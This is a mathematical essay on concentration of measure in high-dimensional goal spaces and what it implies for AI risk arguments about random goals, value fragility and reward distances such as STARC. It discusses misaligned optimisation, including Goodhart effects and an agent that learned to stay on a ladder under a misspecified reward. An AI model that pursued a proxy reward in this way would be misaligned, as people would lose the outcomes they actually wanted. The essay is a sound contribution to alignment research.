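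A score can be very steep in places and still be nearly the same for almost all goals, if hardly any goals lie where it is steep. Suppose a score is 0 up to a cosine of 0.1, rises in a straight line to 1 at a cosine of 0.101, and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so for n = 10,000 the lemma guarantees nothing, but virtually every random goal scores 0. If the ramp instead runs from a cosine of 0 to 0.001, half of all goals score 0 and 46 per cent score 1 (derived here). Klartag notes that it usually suffices for a function to be "Lipschitz on average", and the Poincaré inequality makes this precise for smooth functions by using the average squared slope instead of the maximum slope.

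### Where the median and the threshold lie

Either side of the debate can truthfully report a near-unanimous verdict, depending on where it sets the threshold. Someone who thinks an AI's goal must have a cosine of at least 0.1 with human values will find that virtually all random goals fail, while someone who thinks a goal is dangerous only if it actively opposes human values might set the threshold at −0.1 and find that virtually all of them pass. Increasing the dimension n from 10,000 to 100,000 strengthens both verdicts by the same amount, so the size of goal space is no evidence for one threshold over the other.

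One could argue for a threshold of 0, where the verdict is an even split. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses an agent that optimises a proxy reward instead of the true one. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees (a cosine above 0), the agent's first improvements on the proxy also improve the true reward. But the agent eventually reaches the limit of what any behaviour can achieve in its environment. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true reward. The paper concludes that this becomes more likely as the agent optimises harder. A cosine slightly above 0 might therefore be high enough for a weak optimiser but far too low for a strong one.

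Other writers disagree about how strict the threshold should be. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a narrow target, which implies a high threshold. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences between an AI's utility function and humans' may not be catastrophic, which would allow a lower threshold. For uniformly random goals, this disagreement has almost no effect on the verdict. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 both exclude virtually all goals, and the threshold has to fall to about 0.023 before 1 per cent of them pass.

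Grace's case depends at least as much on where an AI's goal would come from. In another post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace doubts that even a small departure from what is truly good would lose everything, and guesses that values learned through machine learning would come much closer to preserving the world's value than values someone tried to write down. That guess is about the centre of the distribution of goals. The median cosine is 0 only because the uniform measure treats every direction alike, and a process that favours human values even slightly has a different median.

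A small change is enough. Suppose an AI's goal is a uniformly random goal of length 1, plus human values multiplied by some weight, with the total rescaled to length 1. Keep n = 10,000 and the threshold of 0.1 (derived here):

| Weight on human values | Median cosine | Share of goals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 0.1 | about 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.2 | about 0.2 | all but 1 in 1.7 × 10^23 |

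A weight of 0.1 shifts each utility towards the human one by only about a tenth of its typical size. Nobody could detect this by inspecting a single utility, but the combined effect is large because all 10,000 utilities shift towards their human values, while the random parts largely cancel. The KL divergence is about 72 bits in total, but less than a hundredth of a bit per utility.

Sceptics of counting arguments can't assume this shift, though. Whether there is a consistent pull towards human values, and how strong it is, depends on the training. The pull also has to be strong enough for goals to meet the chosen threshold. With a weight of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3, fewer than 1 goal in 10^28 passes.

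## How far a random goal lies from an acceptable one

Suppose a goal is acceptable if its cosine with human values is at least 0.1. With 10,000 dimensions, only 1 random goal in 1.7 × 10^23 is acceptable, but nearly every random goal lies about 0.1 from an acceptable one. This is because a typical random goal is almost at right angles to human values, so adding about a tenth of the human goal to it and rescaling the result to length 1 raises the cosine to 0.1.

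That set is a cap, so the distance is easy to work out. For other shapes we need the expansion theorem, which so far covers only sets that fill at least half of the sphere.

### Expanding a small set

Let A be an acceptable set whose measure p is less than 1/2, and let

r = √(2 ln(2/p) / n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the distance at which the theorem's bound on what an expansion leaves out, 2exp(−nr²/2), equals p.

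Expanding A by any distance d greater than r covers at least half of the sphere. Suppose it covered less than half, and let B be the set of goals left out. B then fills more than half of the sphere, so by the expansion theorem, expanding B by d covers all but at most 2exp(−nd²/2) of the goals. But every goal in B is more than d from A, so this expansion contains no member of A. All of A therefore lies in the part that the expansion of B leaves out, so p is at most 2exp(−nd²/2). Since d is greater than r, that quantity is less than p, which is a contradiction.

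Once the expansion of A covers half of the sphere, the ordinary theorem applies, and a further expansion by s covers all but a fraction 2exp(−ns²/2) of the goals. If 1 per cent of goals are acceptable and n is 10,000, the distance r needed to cover half of the sphere is 0.033, and expanding by another 0.033 leaves out at most 1 per cent of goals. At least 99 per cent of random goals therefore lie within about 0.065 of an acceptable one.

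*Better Gap-Hamming Lower Bounds via Better Round Elimination* (Brody, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar result and applies it to a communication problem. Alice and Bob each hold a point on the sphere and want to find out whether the cosine between the two points is positive or negative while exchanging as few bits as possible. If Alice's opening message is only 100 bits long, there must be some message that she would send for at least 2^-100 of all points. This set of points can be extremely small, but it still expands enough that nearly every point on the sphere is close to one of its members. Alice can therefore swap her point for the nearest one in the set and skip the message, because Bob already knows what it would be. The swap rarely changes the answer, since the problem guarantees that the cosine is not too close to zero.

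The extension also applies to spaces other than the sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use a general version, due to Ledoux, to study attacks on image classifiers. An attacker may want the classifier to mistake an image for one particular class, and the inputs assigned to that class may fill much less than half of the space. If each of the n numbers in an input is uniform between 0 and 1, a target region of measure p adds about √(ln(1/p)/π) to the distance the attacker has to move the input. For p = 1 per cent this is 1.2 in any number of dimensions, while two random inputs with 10,000 numbers are about 41 apart. The result assumes that images are spread smoothly through the space, and the paper's measurements of real images cast doubt on that. The assumption holds by definition for goals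 drawn uniformly.

### The distances

The formula is convenient but slightly loose. The exact worst case is a cap with the same measure as the set. *Information Constrained Optimal Transport* (2020) calls the angle between the centre and the edge of that cap the set's "effective angle".

The table gives the distance within which at least 99 per cent of random goals have an acceptable goal when n is 10,000 (derived here):

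| Measure of the acceptable set | Distance from the formula | Distance if the set is a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| 2^-100 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 2^-1,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 2^-10,000 | 1.21 | 1.02 |

If acceptable goals make up 2^-100 of all goals, or about 1 in 10^30, someone who had drawn a billion random goals a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found one. Yet nearly all the goals drawn would have been within 0.15 of an acceptable one. Making the acceptable set 10,000 times smaller, from 1 per cent of all goals to 1 in a million, adds only about 0.02 to the distance.

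The distance in the last row, 1.02, is almost three-quarters of the typical distance between two random goals, 1.41. At that distance, a random goal is only loosely related to an acceptable one.

### Bits per dimension

A set of measure 2^-1,000 is far from a random goal by the standards of 10,000 dimensions, but in a million dimensions the formula puts 99 per cent of goals within 0.041 of it. The distance depends on the number of bits of selection divided by the number of dimensions. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* gives the reason: in high dimensions, the measure of a cap is roughly the sine of its effective angle raised to the power n. If the acceptable set has measure 2^(−bn), which is b bits per dimension, that sine is about 2^(−b). A typical random goal is 90 degrees from the centre of the cap, so its distance from the edge is about

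√(2 − 2^(1−b))

The result derived here gives 0.12 for a hundredth of a bit per dimension, 0.37 for a tenth of a bit, and 1 for a whole bit.

These figures help to interpret the phrase "not too small" in statements of the theorem. An acceptable set can be so small that a random draw would practically never land in it, and almost every goal can still be close to it. But the set can't be arbitrarily small. If specifying it takes another fixed fraction of a bit for each added dimension, the distance from a typical goal to the set levels off at a fixed value as n grows.

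The number of bits needed to meet a threshold on the cosine grows in proportion to n. With n = 10,000, a threshold of 0.5 requires about 2,080 bits, and the nearest goal that passes lies about 0.52 from a typical random goal. A threshold of 0.99 requires about 28,000 bits, or 2.8 per dimension, and the distance is 1.31 (derived here). Practically no random goals pass either threshold, but the distances are very different. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the target is narrow, whether random goals are near misses depends on how narrow it is per dimension.

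One bit per dimension has a simple interpretation. Suppose a goal is acceptable if it gives every one of the 10,000 utilities the same sign as humans do, so that it likes what they like and dislikes what they dislike. Each sign is right half the time, so p is exactly 2^-10,000. If only 100 particular signs have to be right, p is 2^-100. We can find the nearest acceptable goal directly, by setting each offending utility to zero and rescaling (derived here):

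| Signs that must be right | Typical distance | Typical distance to a cap of the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The real distances are necessarily shorter than those for caps. A random goal is still far from one with all the signs right, because about half of its utilities need to change.

### Small sets that are close to everything

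Caps are the worst case, and a set that is spread out can lie much closer to a random goal. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* shows that, for any d up to 1, some collection of fewer than (2/d)^n points comes within d of every point on the sphere. With d = 0.1 and n = 10,000, that is fewer than 10^13,011 goals. A finite collection has measure zero, so a random draw has no chance of hitting any of these goals, but every goal is within 0.1 of one of them. A large measure therefore guarantees closeness but isn't necessary for it.

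On strings of bits, every non-empty set has positive measure, so we can ask how small a set can be and still lie close to every string. *Efficient sphere-covering and converse measure concentration via generalized coding theorems* studies this question by looking for sets with the largest possible boundary, whereas the usual problem is to find those with the smallest. For strings of 10,000 yes-or-no judgements, choosing the set's members at random is close to the best method. A set of measure about 2^-1,925 can then come within 300 flips of every string. If a set of the same measure consists instead of the strings with the fewest ones, a typical string is about 2,500 flips from it (derived here).

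So p alone can't show that acceptable goals are far from random ones. The distance also depends on how the acceptable goals are arranged. If a goal must resemble a single list of human values to be acceptable, the acceptable set is a cap, and the worst-case distances apply. If many unrelated goals would be acceptable, the distances could be much shorter.

Whole families of goals can also lie close to acceptable ones. According to *High-dimensional tennis balls* (2019), a small expansion of even an exponentially small set can contain every point of a lower-dimensional sphere whose dimension grows in proportion to n. The proof takes a random lower-dimensional sphere and covers it with a finite net of points. A partial expansion of the set contains nearly every point of the full sphere, so it probably contains the whole net, and expanding the set a little further covers the points in between.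 The argument can fail when the set shrinks too fast with n.

Suppose the acceptable set has measure 2^-100 in 10,000 dimensions, and we draw 50 random goals. With a probability of more than 99 per cent, every weighted mixture of the 50, once rescaled to length 1, lies within 0.44 of an acceptable goal (derived here). That is about three times the distance guaranteed for a single random goal, which was 0.15.

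### The thin margin of acceptable goals

The theorem also applies to unacceptable goals. If p is at most 1/2, the unacceptable goals fill at least half of the sphere, and their expansion covers nearly all of it, including nearly all of the acceptable set.

Suppose exactly half of all goals are acceptable and they form a hemisphere. With n = 10,000, 99 per cent of them lie within 0.026 of the equator, where the unacceptable goals begin. For any other acceptable set of the same size, the corresponding distance is the same or shorter. *The Capacity of the Relay Channel* (2017) states the general result that the measure of a high-dimensional sphere concentrates around the boundary of any set of probability 1/2.

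The smaller the set of acceptable goals, the closer its members lie to unacceptable ones. If 1 per cent of goals are acceptable, 99 per cent of those lie within 0.014 of an unacceptable goal. This distance falls to 0.004 for a set of measure 2^-100 and to 0.0012 for 2^-1,000 (derived here). These distances are upper limits because they assume the set is a cap. Moving towards the centre of a cap reduces the remaining area so quickly that almost every member is just inside the edge, so an acceptable goal drawn at random is likely to be only just acceptable.

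The distances can be smaller still. In the earlier example, the AI brings about whichever of 10,000 outcomes it rates highest, 100 of them are acceptable, and p is 1/100. The top utility in a random goal is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above average, and the highest utility among the 100 acceptable outcomes is about 2.5 above. Raising the utility of that acceptable outcome by about 1.35 standard deviations makes the AI choose it and moves the goal by less than 0.014. The step from an acceptable goal to an unacceptable one is typically even smaller. The two highest utilities in a random goal differ on average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the top outcome is acceptable, the runner-up probably isn't, and reversing their order typically takes a step of about 0.002 (derived here).

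Nearly every goal has a short step that would change the verdict, but if the acceptable goals form a hemisphere, a random step of the same length seldom does. Brody and colleagues use the standard fact that a random flat cut through the centre of a sphere separates two points with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by π. The probability is the same if the cut is fixed and the two points are placed at random, with the same angle between them. A random step of 0.026 therefore changes the verdict for only about 0.8 per cent of goals, although 99 per cent of goals have some step of that length that would change it (derived here).

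An inequality due to Baernstein and Taylor implies that, of all sets with a given measure, a cap is the one a goal is least likely to enter or leave when it moves to a random nearby point. If the acceptable goals are scattered in tiny patches, a small random step can change the verdict almost as often as drawing a new goal would. The existence of a harmful step therefore depends only on the measure of the acceptable set, but whether accidental errors are dangerous also depends on its shape.

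### Near-unanimity or fragility

Combining the two directions shows that, for n = 10,000, either fewer than 1 per cent of uniformly random goals are acceptable, fewer than 1 per cent are unacceptable, or at least 99 per cent of all goals lie within 0.047 of a goal with the opposite verdict (derived here). In a million dimensions, the distance is 0.0047. This holds however the acceptable set is chosen.

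A goal's verdict is secure if every goal within d of it gets the same verdict. A securely acceptable goal and a securely unacceptable one must be at least 2d apart along the surface of the sphere, because their neighbourhoods can't overlap. The short proof of the expansion theorem limits the size of two separated sets. With the sharper constant in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, the product of the two secure groups' measures is at most ¼exp(−nd²).

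With n = 10,000 and d = 0.03, the product of the two shares is at most 0.00003, so the securely acceptable and the securely unacceptable goals can't both exceed 0.6 per cent of the total. With d = 0.05, they can't both exceed 2 in a million. If a high-dimensional goal space is divided into two sizeable groups with a comfortable gap between them, most goals fall in the gap.

Setting a smooth score's threshold far from the median avoids this fragility, but acceptable and unacceptable goals are then no longer evenly split. The farther the threshold is from the median, the larger the change needed to flip a typical verdict, and the smaller the share of goals on the other side. For example, a cosine threshold of 0.1 gives a typical goal a margin of about 0.1 but makes acceptable goals vanishingly rare.

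But a verdict isn't secure just because it holds for nearly every goal. An acceptable set of measure 2^-100 is a negligible share of all goals, yet nearly every goal lies within 0.15 of it. For typical unacceptable goals to be at least 0.5 from any acceptable one, the acceptable set must have measure below about 2^-1,600 (derived here).

These distances limit what both sides of the debate about AI risk can claim. Anyone who answers the counting argument by holding that a tenth of random goals would be acceptable must also accept that 99 per cent of those lie within 0.018 of an unacceptable goal. If almost no goals are acceptable, it doesn't follow that the typical goal is far from an acceptable one, because the acceptable set would have to be much smaller than "almost none" suggests. A step of 0.018 could change what the AI does completely or hardly at all, so its effect on people is a separate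 question.

### Finding the nearby goal

The theorem proves that a nearby acceptable goal exists, but gives no method for finding it. Suppose the acceptable set is a cap with a measure of 1 per cent, and the starting point is a typical random goal, on the equator. The nearest acceptable goal is about 0.023 away, straight towards the centre of the cap. A step of 0.065 in that direction would easily reach the cap, but a step of the same length in a random direction would reach it only about once in 10^300 attempts (derived here).

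On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the cap's centre. A step of 0.065 reaches the cap only if the cosine between its direction and that of the centre is at least 0.36, and random directions almost never come close to that. Finding a suitable direction by luck takes about 1,000 bits of selection, whereas drawing new goals until one is acceptable takes fewer than 7. Someone searching blindly therefore gains nothing from having an acceptable goal nearby, and does better by starting again than by making small corrections.

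A cap is close to the worst case for this kind of search too. In *An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres*, Barnes, Özgür and Wu (2018) considered a given set and a neighbourhood of a random point wide enough to reach a cap of the same measure. They proved that in high dimensions the neighbourhood almost always overlaps the set at least about as much as it would overlap that cap. They could not get this from the usual theorem about Lipschitz functions, because the overlap can change extremely steeply from one point to the next, so they used Baernstein and Taylor's inequality. The guarantee is weak in practice, since the overlap with a cap can be as little as 1 part in 10^300 of the neighbourhood.

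The members of a scattered set can be hard to find even when the set is easier to hit. In the example with strings of bits, every string is within 300 flips of a member of the set. But more than 10^583 strings lie within that distance, and on average only about 10,000 of them belong to the set, so checking them one by one is hopeless without some pattern to exploit.

Guided steps can do much better than random ones. Someone who could measure a smooth score exactly could nudge each of the 10,000 utilities in turn, see which changes raise the score, and combine them into a step in the right direction. Learning only whether each goal passes or fails would not help, because almost every nudged goal would fail. Training also pushes an AI in particular directions, and its success depends on how closely those match the direction needed. In the cap example, a step of 0.065 would succeed if its direction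 had a cosine of 0.4 with the needed one. A push unrelated to the needed direction would do no better than a random one, and a push in the opposite direction would move the goal further from the acceptable ones, however close they were at the start.

The nearest acceptable goal is also a poor one to aim for, because it lies on the edge of the acceptable set. In the example where all 10,000 signs have to match, the nearest acceptable goal to a random one is indifferent to about 5,000 outcomes, the ones for which the random goal had the wrong sign. Even a tiny error in any of these utilities could turn indifference back into the wrong preference. A margin of safety requires going farther than the distances in the tables, into a part of the acceptable set that random draws hardly ever reach.

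## Formal models of goals: which distances and scores make the theorems apply

We can learn something about an AI's behaviour from the distances in the last section only if nearby goals lead it to act similarly. Researchers who study reward functions have tried to define a distance with that property.

Formal models of goals usually use a Markov decision process, which describes an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, such as positions on a board, and a finite set of actions. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities for the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much.

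With 32 states and 4 actions there are 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 possible steps, so a reward function is a list of 4,096 numbers. Many different lists rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC ("standardised reward comparison"), a family of distances that removes differences that don't affect this ranking before measuring how far apart two reward functions are.

### From reward functions to a sphere

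Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, and neither does potential shaping, which moves reward from one time to another. Suppose an agent gets 9 extra points for entering a room and loses 10 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 9, so passing through the room is worth the same as before. Reward can also be moved between the possible results of a single action without changing the ranking, if the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to rain or sunshine with equal probability, a reward of 2 for rain and 0 for sunshine has the same average as a reward of 1 for either.

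Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved earlier that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the version of STARC that best fits the geometry. This version has three steps.

1. Consider all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the results of an action. Choose the shortest of them.
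2. Divide it by its length.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice between outcomes, the procedure just subtracts the average and rescales, as we did with the plot of land.

Step 1 is a perpendicular projection that removes most of the dimensions. The number left is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, so the 4,096 dimensions in the example become 96. Every goal ends up on the unit sphere in those 96 dimensions, except reward functions that give every policy the same score. If someone draws the original 4,096 numbers independently from a bell curve, the resulting point is uniformly distributed on that sphere (derived here), so both theorems apply.

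But the n in the formulas is now 96. Expanding a hemisphere by 0.05 covers 99.9 per cent of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions but only 69 per cent of one in 96, so counting the numbers in a reward function can greatly exaggerate the effect of high dimension. To get a goal space of 10,000 dimensions, we need something like 2,500 states with 5 actions each, and a reward function for that environment is a list of 31 million numbers.

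The order of the steps also matters, because raw distance fails even between reward functions of equal length unless the shaping is removed first. Skalse and Abate take a goal and its exact reverse, shrink both until they are almost zero, and add the same large shaping term to each. The resulting reward functions have the same length and are almost identical as lists, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. The same construction is a problem for inferring goals from behaviour. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead an observer to infer almost the opposite goal.

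### What the distance guarantees

Suppose an AI switches from one policy to another because its own reward function rates the new policy at least as highly. Regret is the value lost in the switch by the standard of a different reward function, say the humans' one. Skalse and colleagues prove that this regret is at most

U × (humans' best possible value − their worst) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: for any two reward functions, there is some switch that the AI would accept and that costs humans at least that much. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

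Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance based on ordinary length had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD. Using sums of absolute values instead of ordinary length raised STARC's correlation to 0.87.

The constants are harmless in a fixed environment but matter a great deal as the dimension grows. For a single choice among n outcomes, the smallest U that works is about √(2n), or 141 for n = 10,000 (derived here). A step of 0.03 on the sphere is a STARC distance of 0.015, so the bound on regret is 2.1 times the range from the humans' best outcome to their worst. The bound is therefore uninformative, because regret can never exceed that range.

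The expansion theorem gives distances that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but U grows in proportion to √n, so the two cancel exactly. If 1 per cent of goals are acceptable, nearly every goal is within 6.5/√n of an acceptable one, and the regret bound at that distance is 4.6 times the full range whether n is a thousand or a billion (derived here). Increasing the dimension therefore brings goals closer together on the sphere but doesn't make it any safer to swap one for another.

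For a typical goal the bound is somewhat better than for the worst one. A typical goal's 10,000 utilities run from about −0.038 to 0.038. After a step of 0.03, the worst-case regret is between 0.8 and 55 per cent of that range (derived here). It is lowest if the step changes all the utilities by equal amounts, and highest if it lowers one utility and raises another. The distance is 0.03 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

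### How far apart two random reward functions are

Skalse and Abate remark that almost all reward functions are at a distance close to 0.5 from each other, but their own definition gives about 0.71. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are nearly at right angles, so the straight-line distance between them is about √2, and the definition halves that. About 98 per cent of random pairs are between 0.70 and 0.72 apart in 10,000 dimensions, and about 95 per cent are between 0.63 and 0.78 apart in 96 dimensions (derived here).

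A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or a cosine of 0.5, which practically no random pair reaches in 10,000 dimensions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a formula that converts 0.5 into 60 degrees, but it too describes a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. The figure of 0.5 would be right for orthogonal reward functions if the distance were the angle divided by 180 degrees. It is also right when one of the two reward functions is indifferent between all policies, because that function stays at the centre of the sphere.

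The slip changes how to read some of their results but does not affect the proofs. One of these results is that an observer who is even slightly wrong about an agent's discount factor cannot be sure of inferring its goal to within 0.5. An error of 0.5 is large, but considerably smaller than the error from guessing a goal at random.

Measured distances between reward functions can also be close to √2, or about 1.41. Skalse and colleagues estimated such distances for a simulated robot arm, without halving them. The estimated distance from the true reward function was 1.38 for a random one, 1.71 instead of 2 for the reverse of the true one, and 0.90 instead of 0 for a version that differed only by potential shaping. They attributed the errors to noise in the estimates. Noise in many dimensions behaves like a random component added to each goal, so it pulls every estimate towards 1.41, from above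 as well as from below (derived here).

### Optimising an approximate goal

There is a simple argument that approximate goals are safe to optimise. Suppose an AI's utility for each outcome differs from the humans' utility by at most e. Let x be the best outcome for humans and y the one the AI picks.

- Humans value x at no more than the AI's utility for x, plus e.
- Humans value y at no less than the AI's utility for y, minus e.
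- The AI picked y, so its utility for y is at least as high as its utility for x.

Humans therefore lose at most 2e. If the AI's scores are never off by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, humans lose at most 2 points, however powerful the AI is. On this view, hard optimisation ends badly only if the AI's goal is far off for some outcomes, typically ones unlike anything in its training.

The argument is correct, but it requires the two goals to be close on every outcome, which a short distance on the sphere doesn't ensure. In a goal of length 1 with 10,000 outcomes, a typical utility is about 0.01 in size. If a step of 0.03 is spread evenly, every utility changes by 0.0003, and the most that can be lost is 0.0006, less than 1 per cent of the range from best to worst. If the same step goes into a single utility, that utility rises by three standard deviations, enough to make any one of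 about 2,000 outcomes the AI's favourite (derived here). The value of e is then 0.03, and the bound of 2e is more than three-quarters of the range.

The argument also bounds the loss only as measured by the goal that the AI's goal resembles. If that goal is acceptable but isn't the humans' own, an AI whose utilities are all within e of it will pick something nearly optimal under that goal. Humans may still get nothing they want, because a goal can count as acceptable for a single feature, such as which outcome it ranks first.

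### When an optimiser picks one outcome

The earlier example, in which an AI brings about its favourite of 10,000 outcomes and 100 of them are acceptable, separates the two theorems. Now let the number of outcomes grow while 1 per cent of them remain acceptable (derived here):

| Number of outcomes | Share of goals that are acceptable | Typical step that makes a goal acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.24 |
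| 10,000 | 1% | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.001 |

The step in the last column raises the utility of the best-rated acceptable outcome until it overtakes the favourite. This step gets shorter as n grows, as the expansion theorem implies, but the share of random goals that favour an acceptable outcome doesn't move towards 0 or 100 per cent. If half of the outcomes were acceptable, random goals would split evenly in two dimensions or a million.

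Lévy's lemma doesn't apply to this verdict because the AI's choice jumps when one outcome's utility overtakes another's. Grading the outcomes instead of passing or failing them doesn't help. If the score is the human value of whatever the AI picks, an AI with a random goal gets the score of a random outcome. The standard deviation of this score is about an eighth of the range between the humans' worst outcome and their best, while the cosine with human values is nearly constant across random goals, with a standard deviation of only a two-hundredth of its range.

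The two scores are still related. Suppose human values are themselves a typical point on the sphere, and we draw the AI's goal at random from all the goals that have a given cosine with them. On a scale where 0 is an average outcome and 100 is the humans' best, the result for 10,000 outcomes is as follows (derived here):

| Cosine with human values | Average human value of the AI's pick | Chance that the pick is worse than an average outcome |
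|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50 | about 1% |
| 0.9 | 90 | practically zero |

In this model, a goal that is 90 per cent right delivers on average 90 per cent of what humans could have had. This average does not drop suddenly as the goal becomes less accurate.

But a cosine close to 1 does not guarantee humans a good outcome. Suppose an AI assigns the same utilities as humans to 9,999 outcomes, but gives the remaining one, the humans' worst, slightly more utility than their best. Its goal is 0.077 away from theirs and has a cosine of 0.997 with human values, yet the AI brings about their worst outcome. A random error of the same size would have lowered their utility by about 0.3 per cent on average.

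### The fragility of value as a dispute about distance

Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether value is fragile. Yudkowsky originally claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is steered by something that has inherited human values reliably and in detail. Many people drew the broader conclusion that getting an AI's values slightly wrong loses nearly everything. Grace doubted this. Someone writing a description of a face may forget to mention nostrils, but a machine learning system that has seen many faces makes milder errors, and Grace expected the same of learned values.

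The examples above suggest that the two sides have different kinds of error in mind. Grace's expectation holds if errors are unrelated to one another and spread over thousands of outcomes, while the fragility argument holds if an error falls on a single outcome that an optimiser can reach. This is so even though the two goals are equally far from human values on the sphere. Forgetting something altogether, like the nostrils, is a concentrated error.

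One reply to Grace was that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone specifies a distance. Two descriptions of a good life may seem almost the same to a person but be far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the other way round. Optimists answered that machine learning is good at acquiring human-like notions of similarity. Pessimists doubted that this would extend from images to values, and pointed out that nobody knows how to check. Distance on the sphere can't settle the matter because it treats all outcomes as separate and equally important, which neither people nor trained networks do.

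Another reply was that fragility depends on what happens after the error as well as on its size. An error that would hardly matter in a system people can keep adjusting may do great harm in one that optimises a flawed goal without limit and that nobody can correct. Defenders of the original framing thought one could choose a distance that accounts for these circumstances.

STARC does this for one kind of circumstance, the way the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a grid and two reward functions. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to step right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the two functions give the same average reward for every action. On a dry floor, the robot moves as intended, so one function rewards it for stepping right and the other for stepping left. The distance between the functions is 0 on the slippery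 floor and 1 on the dry one. But STARC compares the rankings of all policies, regardless of which AI will use them, so it leaves out how hard the AI optimises.

How an AI chooses, given its goal, can matter more than anything else. Suppose an AI doesn't always choose its favourite outcome, but each extra standard deviation of value it places on an outcome makes it about 2.7 times as likely to choose that outcome. (Skalse and Abate use such agents, called Boltzmann-rational, to model human behaviour.) With 10,000 outcomes, the AI's choice is spread over thousands of them. The expected human value of that choice changes smoothly with the goal, and typically very slowly. By the Poincaré inequality, the standard deviation of this expected value across random goals is about a sixtieth of that for an AI that always takes its favourite (derived here).

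So Lévy's result, in its average form, applies to mild optimisers: for nearly every random goal, humans get a roughly average outcome. In the example with 100 acceptable outcomes, nearly every random goal gives a mild optimiser about a 1 per cent chance of reaching one of them. With a hard optimiser, 1 per cent of goals always lead to an acceptable outcome and the rest never do. But even with exactly the humans' own goal, a mild optimiser would on average achieve an outcome only one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 3.8 for a hard optimiser.

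Some goals are not fragile under either kind of optimiser. The goals of making at least one paperclip and making as many as possible sound similar, but an AI with the first goal can satisfy it almost at once and leave the rest of the world alone. People who mainly want to avoid suffering have less to fear from random goals, because most random goals don't require any suffering. Both cases depend on what the numbers in a goal represent, which is not taken into account when goals are drawn uniformly from a sphere.

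### Means treated as ends

A small error can also be disastrous when there are very few dimensions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. Its attempts to leave rarely succeed, but when one does, the agent reaches an instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there, one move takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward and then sends it back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or the instrumental one.

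Let the large reward be 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state be 1 per cent per step. An agent that always moves on averages 0.97 points per step. Suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that it gives 5 points per step in the instrumental state, because being there is a good sign. The agent can average 5 points per step under this function by going to the instrumental state and staying there. Under the true reward function, it then averages −1, the worst average any policy can produce.

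People make this mistake whenever they reward progress as well as success. Marklund and colleagues define a "degree of conflation", the weight a reward function gives to a state's future prospects when it mixes them with the true reward. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, the agent gets the worst possible average if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

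Standard methods of learning rewards from human choices can produce the error on their own. If people prefer one step to another because of where it leads, but the algorithm assumes they like the step for its own sake, it learns the value of where the step leads instead of the reward for the step itself. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from such a reward function. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

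This doesn't contradict the 2e argument, which also holds for average rewards. The agent's reward function is off by 6 points in one state, so e is 6 and the argument allows a loss of up to 12. But every policy's true average lies between −1 and 0.97, so a limit of 12 excludes nothing (derived here). The error of 6 is about three times the width of that range. It is small only next to the reward of 100, which the agent can collect at most about once in 102 steps.

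The usual distance on the sphere does not capture this. If we subtract its average from each of the two lists of rewards and rescale both lists to length 1, the angle between them is only 3 degrees and half the distance between them is 0.026 (derived here). A regret bound like the one Skalse and colleagues prove would need a constant of at least 38 in this environment, and a larger one if the terminal goal were harder to reach.

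They also allow rescaling a reward function by dividing it by the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can achieve under it. The terminal goal is then worth about 51 by the true reward and 20 by the agent's, so the two functions are far apart. But reward functions rescaled this way lie on a surface with flat faces, like a cube's, rather than on a round sphere, so even Gromov and Milman's extension of the expansion theorem does not cover them (derived here).

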